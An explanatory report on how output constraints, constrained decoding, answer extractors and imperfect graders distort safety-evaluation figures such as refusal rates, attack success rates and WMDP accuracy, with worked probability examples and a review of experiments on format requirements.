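# How answer extraction and output constraints distort safety evaluation results

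## How a model's reply becomes a safety score

Safety evaluations test how a language model handles dangerous material. Some send it harmful requests and count how often it declines or helps. Others ask exam-style questions to find out how much hazardous knowledge it holds. In both cases, evaluators reduce the replies, often thousands of them, to a number. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) define a safety score as a single figure for a whole benchmark that serves as evidence about safe behaviour. They note that the release policies of Anthropic and OpenAI rest partly on such evidence.

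The most common safety scores are percentages of prompts or replies. A refusal is a reply that declines a request for safety or policy reasons, and the refusal rate is the share of prompts that receive one. An abstention is a reply that declines to answer because evidence or knowledge is missing. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the evaluator's grading method labels the reply as harmful help. Tests of dangerous knowledge usually report accuracy. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) states that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help a malicious user, while a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe. This interpretation assumes that a low score comes from ignorance, but a model that knows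 the answers can also score low if it declines to give them.

### The measurement chain

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a benchmark as a chain of five stages, each of which works on the output of the stage before. They write the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as a nested formula:

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

The formula is applied from the inside out. *D* is the dataset of test items, with their correct answers if the test has any. *P* turns each item into a prompt and adds instructions, worked examples and any required answer format. *I* is inference, in which the model generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Settings at this stage include how randomly the model chooses tokens, a length limit, and stop sequences, which are strings that end generation when they appear. *E* is extraction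 and scoring, which finds the answer in the raw output and labels it. *A* is aggregation, which combines the labels into one figure.

This formula contains the model and five components that the evaluator chooses, so a score depends on both the model and the pipeline. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using this scheme and found that one choice in the pipeline could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

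The denominator policy is an evaluation setting that determines whether invalid responses count in the total from which a rate is computed. A response is invalid if the evaluator cannot extract an answer from it, for whatever reason. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning test, counts invalid responses as incorrect, while *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them when calculating accuracy.

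Even a test that is easy to set up can have several versions. Epoch AI, a research group, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Two of the prompts require a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter, and one of these also tells the model to think step by step first. A third asks for the letter without saying where to put it. The fourth invites step-by-step thinking but doesn't specify an answer format. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single implementation varied just as much. The prompt therefore mattered little in this case, though Epoch AI adds that earlier models were more sensitive. Models also have little reason to refuse science questions, but they may refuse questions in a safety test.

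### Ways to constrain a reply

An output constraint is any limit on the form of a reply. The mildest is a format instruction, a request in the prompt to answer in a given form. Epifantsev and colleagues told the model in their multiple-choice runs to output only the letter of the correct answer. A model can still disobey such an instruction, for example by writing a refusal.

Multiple choice limits the content of the answer as well as its format. WMDP uses it so that a program can mark the answers automatically. Unless the choices include an escape option, meaning a permitted value that amounts to "I decline" or "I do not know", the model has to break the format to refuse or abstain.

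Evaluators can also write the start of the reply and let the model continue it. A mild form of this occurred when Epifantsev and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. Each reply opened with an empty reasoning block, so the next token had to be the answer or the start of a refusal. A stronger version would open the reply with "The correct option is", after which a letter is a more natural continuation than a refusal.

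Constrained decoding forces a model's output into a required format by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break that format. Developers usually specify the format as a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values that the output may contain. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises that this method always produces output that fits the schema, and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside the permitted list. This is convenient for applications, but if a safety test's schema permits only the letters A to D, every completed output is an answer, whatever the model would otherwise have written.

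OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value, which the system returns when the model declines a request instead of filling in the schema. Evaluation code has to check for this value. Code that reads only the schema's fields will get no data and may record the refusal as an invalid response.

### Ways to read a reply

Answer extraction is the step that finds the model's answer in its raw output. Much of the public documentation on it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which publishes the evaluation software Inspect. An older guide from the institute, *Log Viewer*, divides scoring into extracting the answer and comparing it with the target, and warns that either step can fail. Extraction may miss an answer because the search pattern is too rigid, and comparison may treat "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers.

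The simplest extraction rules match text. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists several: a search for the correct answer anywhere in the output, a check at its beginning or end, a regular expression (a formal search pattern), and a rule for prompts that tell the model to finish with a line such as "ANSWER: B". The first rule ignores capitalization by default, so if the correct answer is the letter A, the word "can't" counts as a match.

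Many extractors try a strict pattern first and then fall back on looser ones. Berriche and colleagues print an example, which they used for comparison but not for their main scores. This extractor looks for an explicit "Answer:" line, then for a line that consists of one letter, then for a line that starts with one. If none of these match, it converts the text to capitals and accepts any lone letter from A to D. The last step recovers some badly formatted answers, but it also treats the English article "a" as option A.

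Token-probability scoring skips the written reply and takes the option the model rates most probable as its answer. Suppose a model gives 90% to a token that would begin a refusal, 4% to A and less to each of the other three letters. An evaluator who compares only the four letters records A and misses the refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues avoided this by looking at the model's whole vocabulary and counting a refusal whenever the most probable token was not one of the letters.

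Evaluators need a grader to label open-ended replies, which can be a rule, a classifier or a second language model. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes a scheme in which a grader model receives the question, the reply and a criterion, reasons about them and ends with a one-letter grade. A regular expression then extracts the grade from the grader's output, so the score depends on both the grader's interpretation of the reply and the software's parsing of the grade. Tests of refusals often have no reference answer, so the evaluator defines a refusal in the grader's instructions.

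UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that Inspect treats failures at those two points differently. Inspect counts an item as incorrect if the tested model's output lacks the required pattern, but excludes the item from the denominator if the grader's verdict is unreadable. The software labels refusals, format violations, empty replies and grader failures separately, so an analyst can tell them apart later. However, the default accuracy counts both a detected refusal and a wrong answer as zero.

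### Two kinds of distortion

An output constraint can change how the model replies, and extraction can then misinterpret the reply. Both errors may produce the same wrong score, but they need different fixes. A better extractor cannot recover a refusal that the model never wrote, and loosening the constraint does not help if the grader still mislabels the reply.

Epifantsev and colleagues have evidence that an output constraint can change a model's behaviour. They took 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice. When the prompt contained only the question and four options, the model gave a probability of about 0.5 to the token that usually opens its refusals. When they added an instruction to reply with only a letter, that probability fell to about 0.05. They read both figures directly from the model's probabilities, so the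 drop can't be caused by an extraction rule. The figures come from one small model and one benchmark, though Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern.

When an evaluation keeps only text, as most do, the way to separate the two distortions is to ask which stage of the chain changed. Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring from re-generation. Re-scoring applies a new extraction or grading rule to stored outputs. If *y* stands for those outputs, the comparison is between *A*(*E*(*y*)) and *A*(*E′*(*y*)). Both sides use the same model outputs, so any difference comes from the measurement. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to run a different scorer over old logs with one command, without querying the model again. Re-scoring isolates the measurement exactly if the rule is fixed, but a grader model adds some noise because its verdict on a borderline reply can vary from run to run. Re-scoring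 also cannot show which of two rules is right, so somebody has to read the replies to find out.

Re-generation collects new outputs *y′* after a change to the prompt, format or decoding, and compares *A*(*E*(*y*)) with *A*(*E*(*y′*)). The extraction rule is the same for both, but its error rate may differ. Suppose an evaluator identifies refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", then adds an instruction to answer in one word, and the measured refusal rate falls. Some of the fall may be real, because the model now gives answers it used to withhold. The rest may come from refusals shortened to "No", which the phrase list does not contain. The evaluator cannot tell from the two rates alone how much of the fall comes from each cause. Randomness also affects the comparison, because rerunning an unchanged prompt also produces different replies.

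Comparing token-probability scores with written answers fits neither procedure, because token-probability scoring produces no text to re-score. Berriche and colleagues class this comparison separately, as a paired evaluation of two interfaces.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, makes the same division between generating outputs and evaluating them in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). Under the guide, evaluators should always keep the scoring criteria and graders the same across models, but they may vary prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

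### One refusal under four pipelines

Misreading a model's reply can by itself distort a safety score. Suppose a test question asks which of four chemicals would best serve a poisoner, and the answer key lists A. The model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with a request like this."

A grader model that has to decide whether the reply declines will record a refusal. A rule that requires a line beginning "ANSWER:" will find none, so the reply is recorded as a wrong answer if invalid responses count as incorrect, or as missing data if they are left out. The fallback extractor published by Berriche and colleagues would reach its last step, find the "a" in "a request" and record option A. Option A matches the answer key, so the refusal would be scored as a correct and harmful choice.

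Suppose the test has 100 such questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters. The model refuses 60 of them in the same words. It answers the other 40 in the proper format and gets 30 of those right.

| Pipeline | Record for the refusal above | Result for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Grader model that looks for refusals | Refusal | Refusal rate 60% |
| Strict pattern, invalid responses count as incorrect | Wrong answer | Accuracy 30% |
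| Fallback to any lone letter | Harmful choice (A) | Accuracy 45% |
| Strict pattern, invalid responses left out | Missing data | Accuracy 75% |

The score is 45% when the extractor reads all 60 refusals as A, because A is the right answer to 15 of those questions. Under WMDP's interpretation of scores, 30% would suggest that the model knows little more than a guesser, who would get 25%. A score of 75% would suggest that the same model is knowledgeable, but it covers only the 40 questions the model answered, which may well be the milder ones. If the evaluator counted every chosen letter as harmful compliance, the fallback rule would produce an attack success rate of 100% for a model that refused most of the questions.

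### When a format failure is a true failure

In some tests, the form of the answer is part of the task. If a model has to pass records to another program, a record that the program cannot read is a failure, however sensible its content. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) scores replies without an extractable answer as incorrect because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the test's language. Extraction failed for 97.99% of the Korean replies and 13.33% of the English replies from Gemma-3-4B-It, a small Google model. After the Korean extraction procedure was improved, the replies that still failed contained irrelevant explanations, repeated answer choices or no answer at all. This check matters because an extractor built around English could equally have caused a gap this large.

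Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks was meant to measure format compliance, so they credited a correct answer in any form. Most tests of harmful compliance aren't meant to measure it either, because they test whether the model helps. A reply that gives complete instructions for a poison is still harmful help if it comes in broken JSON, the text format that most schemas describe. An evaluator who counts that reply as invalid makes the model look safer than it is.

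## What probability theory says about masked tokens and misread answers

An evaluator can use probability theory to work out on paper how output constraints and grader errors affect a safety score. The calculations show how far the score can differ from the true value even when all the software works as intended.

### Masking one token at a time

Constrained decoding blocks tokens through two operations at each step. It masks the forbidden tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. Then it renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to one again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, which in shortened notation is

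$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the next token and $s_{<t}$ is the sequence before it. $V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of tokens that the constraint *C* allows at that point, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 otherwise. $Z_t$ is the total probability that the unconstrained model assigns to the allowed tokens.

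A token counts as allowed if some valid output can still follow it. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes this decision as local, because it ignores how likely the model is to go on and produce a valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, contrast masking with sampling from the model's own distribution over valid outputs. For a complete output *w* and a set *L* of valid outputs, that distribution is

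$$Q(w) = \frac{P(w)\,\mathbf{1}[w \in L]}{\sum_{w' \in L} P(w')}$$

An evaluator could sample from *Q* by letting the model write freely and throwing away every invalid output. The valid outputs would keep their relative probabilities under the model.

For example, suppose a model starts its output with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). It then writes 1 with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Only A1 and B1 are valid.

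| Output | Probability without a constraint | Model's own odds among valid outputs | Step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| B1 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 86% | 40% |
| Anything else | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |

At the first step both letters are allowed, so the mask changes nothing. At the second step "1" is the only allowed token, so it gets a probability of 1 whichever letter came first. Without the mask, the model would seldom have followed "A" with "1", but it has already generated the "A" by the second step.

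To reproduce the model's own odds while generating from left to right, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that an unconstrained continuation from that token ends up valid. Park and colleagues call this chance the expected future grammaticality. In the example, the weights are 0.6 × 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.9, which restores the 14/86 split. Alpay and Senturk prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) that masking matches the correct distribution at a given step exactly when this chance is the same for every allowed token. They also show that the possible error grows with the ratio between the highest and lowest chance, which is 9 in the example.

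The effect also occurs in real models. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then used masking to restrict the output to 00000 or any five-digit string starting with 1, and only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model assigned about equal probability to 0 and 1 as the first digit, and once the first digit was 0, the only valid string left was 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same format to a hypothetical model for which all 17 valid strings are equally likely. Each should come up about 6% of the time, but if the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, masking yields 00000 in half of all runs.

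Exact sampling from *Q* is usually impractical. Discarding invalid outputs is slow when most are invalid, and the expected future grammaticality depends on every continuation the model might write. Park and colleagues propose a method that starts with ordinary masking and improves its estimates with every sample, so it needs many samples to converge.

However, this gap disappears in the many safety tests where the whole output is a single letter. Every allowed token then completes a valid output, so masking exactly preserves the model's odds among the letters. The mask's only effect is to discard everything else the model might have written, including refusals. The gap can return with longer schemas, such as those with several fields to fill in a fixed order.

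### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer if the prompt is the same with and without the mask, the model starts from the same reasoning, and the constraint allows the correct answer.

The proof is short. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, with *T* tokens. Without a mask, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The mask leaves all of these tokens in place, because the constraint allows the answer, and renormalising divides each of them by the total $Z_t^*$ at that step. Therefore

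$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1^* \times Z_2^* \times \dots \times Z_T^*} \geq P(Y^*)$$

Each $Z_t^*$ is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot make the result smaller. The chance of a correct answer rises if, at any step of that answer, the mask removes a token the model gave some probability. It stays the same if the model would have kept to the format anyway. The result also holds for software that always picks the most probable token, because a correct token that was already the most probable remains so when the mask removes others.

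In the example above, masking raises the probability of B1 from 0.36 to 0.40 and that of A1 from 0.06 to 0.60, so the theorem holds whichever answer is correct. But this comparison counts every invalid output of the unconstrained model as a wrong answer. If the evaluator instead left invalid responses out of the denominator, the unconstrained model would score 86% if B1 were correct, and masking would lower this to 40%. Whether masking raises or lowers the score can therefore depend on how the evaluator counts format failures.

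The three conditions are easy to break. Nguyen and colleagues describe models that wrap their JSON in a Markdown code fence (marker lines before and after the code). If an evaluator accepts such answers as correct but enforces a schema that forbids the fence, the constraint excludes some correct answers and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also fails to apply if the mask covers the reasoning as well as the answer. The mask may remove good lines of reasoning, bad ones or some of each, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect on accuracy cannot be determined in general.

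Evaluators probably break the condition about the prompt more often than the others, because they tend to add a format instruction when they switch on a schema. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the accuracy loss in open-weight models to such instructions and only a small part to masking. This finding is compatible with the theorem, which covers only the mask.

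### When the correct reply is a refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested their theory mainly on maths problems and letter puzzles, where the correct answer fits the format. Applying it to safety tests is an inference from their formula. In a refusal test, the desired reply to a harmful question is a refusal, but a schema that permits only answer letters excludes refusals, so the third condition fails completely.

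Suppose a model is asked a harmful question with two options. It gives a probability of 0.95 to a token that opens a refusal, 0.02 to A and 0.03 to B. If the schema allows only A and B, the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.05. Renormalising multiplies both by 20, so the model answers A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. The refusal rate falls from 95% to zero. It would be zero for any other model under this schema, so it contains no information about the model's willingness to refuse.

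If the test instead measures dangerous knowledge and A is the correct answer, masking raises accuracy on the same outputs from 2% to 40%, in line with the theorem. An evaluator who wants to know what the model could tell a determined attacker may prefer the 40% figure. However, the relative odds of two tokens that the model assigned very low probability may not be a reliable measure of its knowledge.

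Masking also makes different models look alike. A model that never refuses and gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B would produce the same constrained outputs as the one that refuses 95% of the time, so re-scoring those outputs cannot distinguish them. The difference shows only in $Z_1$, the total probability of the allowed tokens at the first step, which is 0.05 for the model that usually refuses and 1 for the other. Evaluators who can see token probabilities could record $Z_1$. Token-probability scoring has the same weakness if it compares only the answer letters, because dividing each letter's probability by the letters' total is the same calculation as masking.

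Structured output can allow refusals. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish format constraints, which fix only the structure, from validity constraints, which also limit the answer's content. In their format-only runs, the answer field accepts any text, so it could hold a refusal. A list of permitted letters is a validity constraint, and this list excludes refusals.

Adding an escape option to the list may not be enough either. Suppose the schema also permits E for "I decline", and the model assigns 0.945 to the first word of a written refusal, 0.005 to E, and 0.02 and 0.03 to A and B as before. After masking, E receives 0.005 / 0.055, or about 9%. The mask does not transfer the written refusal's probability to E, even though the two mean the same thing. The model itself has to put that probability on E, for instance because the prompt explains the option.

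These calculations apply to masks but not to format instructions, which change the model's probabilities in ways no formula predicts. A format instruction alone caused the drop in refusal probability that Epifantsev and colleagues measured.

### Formats that leave no room for reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues' theorem compares answers that follow the same reasoning. A format that permits only a final answer may prevent the reasoning altogether, and *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limits the problems a model can solve.

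Their result concerns formats with a finite number of valid outputs, such as "yes" and "no" or the letters A to D. It applies to transformers, the standard design for language models, with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length. Under such a format, these models can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Problems in this class can be solved by circuits that may get wider but not deeper as the input gets longer, built from gates that turn on when enough of their inputs are on.

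The proof bounds the number of tokens the model generates. A finite set of outputs has a longest member, so this number is at most *N*, however long the question is. Earlier work had shown that a circuit of some fixed depth *d* can reproduce the generation of one token, and the mask adds only a multiplication by zeros and ones. Stacking the circuits for all the tokens gives a depth of about *N* × *d*, which is still fixed.

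One problem that probably lies outside the class is deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point of a network to another. The answer is yes or no, but finding it can require following a chain whose length grows with the network. No such model can solve this problem for networks of every size if it has to answer immediately, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are equal. A model that is allowed to write intermediate steps can solve it, because each token can record one step of the computation. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a format of free reasoning followed by a constrained answer restores this ability.

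The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰. However, training may not find every solution a transformer can express. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, even transformers with written reasoning cannot learn to solve problems outside TC⁰ in a way that extends to longer inputs.

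The result has limited practical force for safety tests. It concerns problems of growing size and does not predict a loss of accuracy on any particular exam question, and many exam questions require only recall. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether it extends to formats with infinitely many valid outputs. It also does not apply to models that reason in a separate block before the constraint takes effect. However, the proof depends on the number of tokens, not on the mask, so it covers an unmasked model that follows an instruction to reply with one letter. A test of dangerous knowledge that allows only a letter may therefore underrate a model on questions that need several steps of calculation and also hide its refusals.

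### How grader errors change a rate

Even if the model replies freely, the grader can mislabel what it wrote. Two numbers describe a grader that sorts replies into harmful and harmless. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that it labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless. If $\theta$ is the true rate of harmful replies, the rate that the grader reports is on average

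$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

The first term counts the harmful replies that the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. When nearly all replies are harmless, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

A grader could have a sensitivity of 0.90 on two models' replies but a specificity of 0.95 on the first model's and 0.99 on the second's, perhaps because the first model tends to discuss the dangerous topic at length before declining.

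| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful replies | 2% | 6% |
| Harmful replies that the grader catches | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Harmless replies that it labels harmful | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Reported attack success rate | 6.7% | 6.3% |

The first model looks slightly worse, even though the second gives harmful help three times as often. Almost three quarters of the replies that count against the first model are harmless.

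A grader's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) constructs an example in which two systems both give harmful help half of the time and a grader is 80% accurate on each. The reported attack success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 for the second. The grader's errors are mostly missed harm on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, so the first rate is too low and the second too high. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that error rates can also vary between attack methods, which can change how the methods rank.

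False alarms accumulate when an attacker gets several attempts and needs only one success. With a false-alarm rate *f* and *K* independent attempts, the probability of at least one false success is $1 - (1 - f)^K$. At a specificity of 0.95 (*f* = 0.05), ten harmless replies produce at least one false success 40% of the time, and fifty do so 92% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, since a grader that misreads one reply will often misread similar ones, and this correlation lowers the probability of at least one false success.

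The formula applies to any yes-or-no label, including "refusal" and "correct answer". It also applies to extraction errors if the extractor records some wrong answers as right and some right answers as wrong at stable rates.

### Working back to the true rate

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

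Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it when language models act as graders. For the first model in the table, it gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 2%. For the second, it gives 0.0534 / 0.89, or 6%. These estimates rank the two models correctly again.

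The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, measures how well the grader separates harmful replies from harmless ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that the correction requires a nonzero *J*. At zero, the grader labels both kinds of reply as harmful equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. The variance of the corrected estimate also grows with 1/*J*², so halving *J* roughly quadruples the variance.

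Evaluators have to estimate the two error rates from replies that people have labelled, and the uncertainty in those estimates is a serious problem when harm is rare. Suppose the specificity of 0.95 comes from 200 harmless replies, ten of which the grader labelled harmful. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.98. If the reported rate is 6.7%, a specificity of 0.98 gives a true rate of 5.3%. A specificity of 0.92 gives a negative rate, because the grader would be expected to flag 8% of replies even if none were harmful. Evaluators therefore can't tell from these data whether the model never gives harmful replies or gives them in about one case out of twenty.

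*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier of similar peer-review comments and sets negative results to zero. The result is negative whenever the reported rate is below 3.2%, a threshold that comes from three errors on 94 labelled examples. A corrected rate of zero can thus mean that the true rate is too low for the grader to measure.

A larger test does not remove the bias from grading errors. With 100 replies from the first model, the confidence interval around the reported 6.7% is roughly 2% to 12%, which includes the true rate of 2%. With 10,000 replies, the interval shrinks to between 6.2% and 7.2% and excludes the true rate. More test items reduce only random variation, so the average converges on the wrong number. To reduce the bias, evaluators need a better grader or more human labels.

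Measuring the grader's errors on one model and reusing them for others requires fewer labels, but it can make the estimates worse, as it would in the example. Applying the first model's specificity of 0.95 to the second model would "correct" its rate from 6.3% to 1.6%, though the second model would still look safer than the first. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real data from MMLU-Pro, a general exam for language models. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Sharing error rates between these two models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before trusting a shared correction, which requires some of the labels that sharing would have saved.

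Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that starts from the human labels. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes the harmful rate from a human-labelled sample, adds the grader's rate on the whole test, and subtracts the grader's rate on the sample. If people label 2% of the sample as harmful, and the grader's rate is 7% on the sample and 6.7% on the whole test, the estimate is 1.7%. A refined version gives the grader less weight when its labels are less informative, and in Fiedler's simulations it degraded less than the Rogan–Gladen estimator as *J* fell. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, used prediction-powered inference to correct for an answer extractor that was right 95% to 99% of the time.

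Both corrections estimate what people would have found by reading the replies, so neither can recover refusals that a mask kept out of those replies.

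## Experiments on reasoning under a required output format

Researchers have measured how a required format affects accuracy on mathematics, logic and science questions. Models seldom refuse such questions, so a lower score usually means that the model reasoned worse or that the evaluator failed to read its answer. Much of the debate has been about how to tell these two apart. The rest has been about whether the format instruction or the software that enforces it makes the reasoning worse.

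### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the debate with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested five models on three reasoning tasks. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems, Last Letter requires joining the last letters of four names, and Shuffled Objects requires tracking objects through a series of swaps. The models answered either in ordinary text or in a machine-readable format (JSON, XML or YAML) with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer.

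Tam and colleagues reported that asking for a particular JSON schema lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 75% to 49% for Llama 3 8B and from 87% to 23% for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. When they asked for JSON without specifying the fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered to 75% and Claude 3 Haiku to 87%.

The worst results came from JSON mode, which makes a model output valid JSON but doesn't enforce a schema. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 57% to 2% and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 65% to 1%. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model produced its answer before any reasoning.

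*Let Me Speak Freely?* concluded that extraction errors were not the main cause of the accuracy lost under required formats. This holds for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, which lost 42 points in JSON although only 0.15% of its replies failed to parse. It probably doesn't hold for Claude 3 Haiku on GSM8K, where 60% of the JSON replies failed to parse. JSON improved accuracy on some tasks. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode raised its accuracy from 42% to 85%.

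The strongest criticism came from .txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding. Kurt, writing for the company in *Say What You Mean*, pointed out that the text and JSON-mode prompts were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, describe a schema or mention JSON.

Kurt also re-scored one set of Llama 3 8B's stored text replies to Last Letter. A strict search pattern gave an accuracy of 35%. Claude 3 Haiku, which Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers, gave 57%, and a wider set of patterns gave 61%. Changing only the extraction method thus moved the score by up to 26 points. Kurt wrote the wider patterns after seeing which replies the strict one had missed, so 61% may be slightly too high.

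Kurt then reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Constrained decoding scored slightly higher than unconstrained output on all three: 78% to 77% on GSM8K, 77% to 73% on Last Letter, and 44% to 41% on Shuffled Objects. Last Letter has only 150 test questions, so its four-point lead is a difference of six questions.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated this work and got similar results for Llama 3 8B but different ones for GPT-4o-mini. Enforcing a schema barely changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GSM8K and Last Letter, but lowered it from 95% to 90% on Shuffled Objects, and from 93% to 66% when the prompt included three worked examples. Castillo improved the prompts but could not close the gap. However, the text and JSON prompts each described their own format, so the experiment does not show whether the format instruction or the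 mask enforcing the schema caused the loss.

The dispute thus discredited much of the original evidence. Many of the largest accuracy losses came from poor prompts, field order or unreadable replies, but at least one model still lost accuracy on one task even with careful prompts.

### Separating the instruction from the mask

Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* (April 2026) to measure the two possible causes separately. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four available only through their developers' interfaces. The tasks were competition mathematics, the GPQA-Diamond science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language.

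The experiments on the three reasoning tasks started with a free-text baseline whose prompt did not mention any format. The second condition added a format instruction, which could include a description of the schema, worked examples or both. The third kept the same prompt and added constrained decoding, so any change between the second and third conditions comes from the decoding constraint.

Correct answers counted even if the reply broke the format. This was harder to ensure in mathematics, where the same answer can be written in many ways. The average loss in mathematics was initially 10.1 points when measured with a rule-based extractor. Lee and colleagues read some of the replies, found correct answers that the extractor had missed, and replaced the extractor with a grader model. The loss shrank to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss was measurement error. The problem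 was worst in Markdown, where the grader accepted 10.5% of replies that the extractor had rejected, compared with 3.3% in free text.

The open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the reasoning tasks in free text, 57.3% with a format instruction, and 55.7% with both the instruction and constrained decoding. The instruction therefore accounts for about 70% of the total loss. The table gives the averages for each model.

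| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change with format instruction | Change with instruction and constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
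| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Of 72 combinations of model, task and format tested for the open-weight models, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. The effect appeared with the formatting instruction alone in 36 of these, and only under constrained decoding in the other three. Constrained decoding raised the share of validly formatted replies from 56% to 92% but did not make the answers more accurate.

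The three newest closed models lost nothing on average from the instruction. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to special training, training in general or scale. They tested only four closed models, and their open-weight models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about open and closed models in general.

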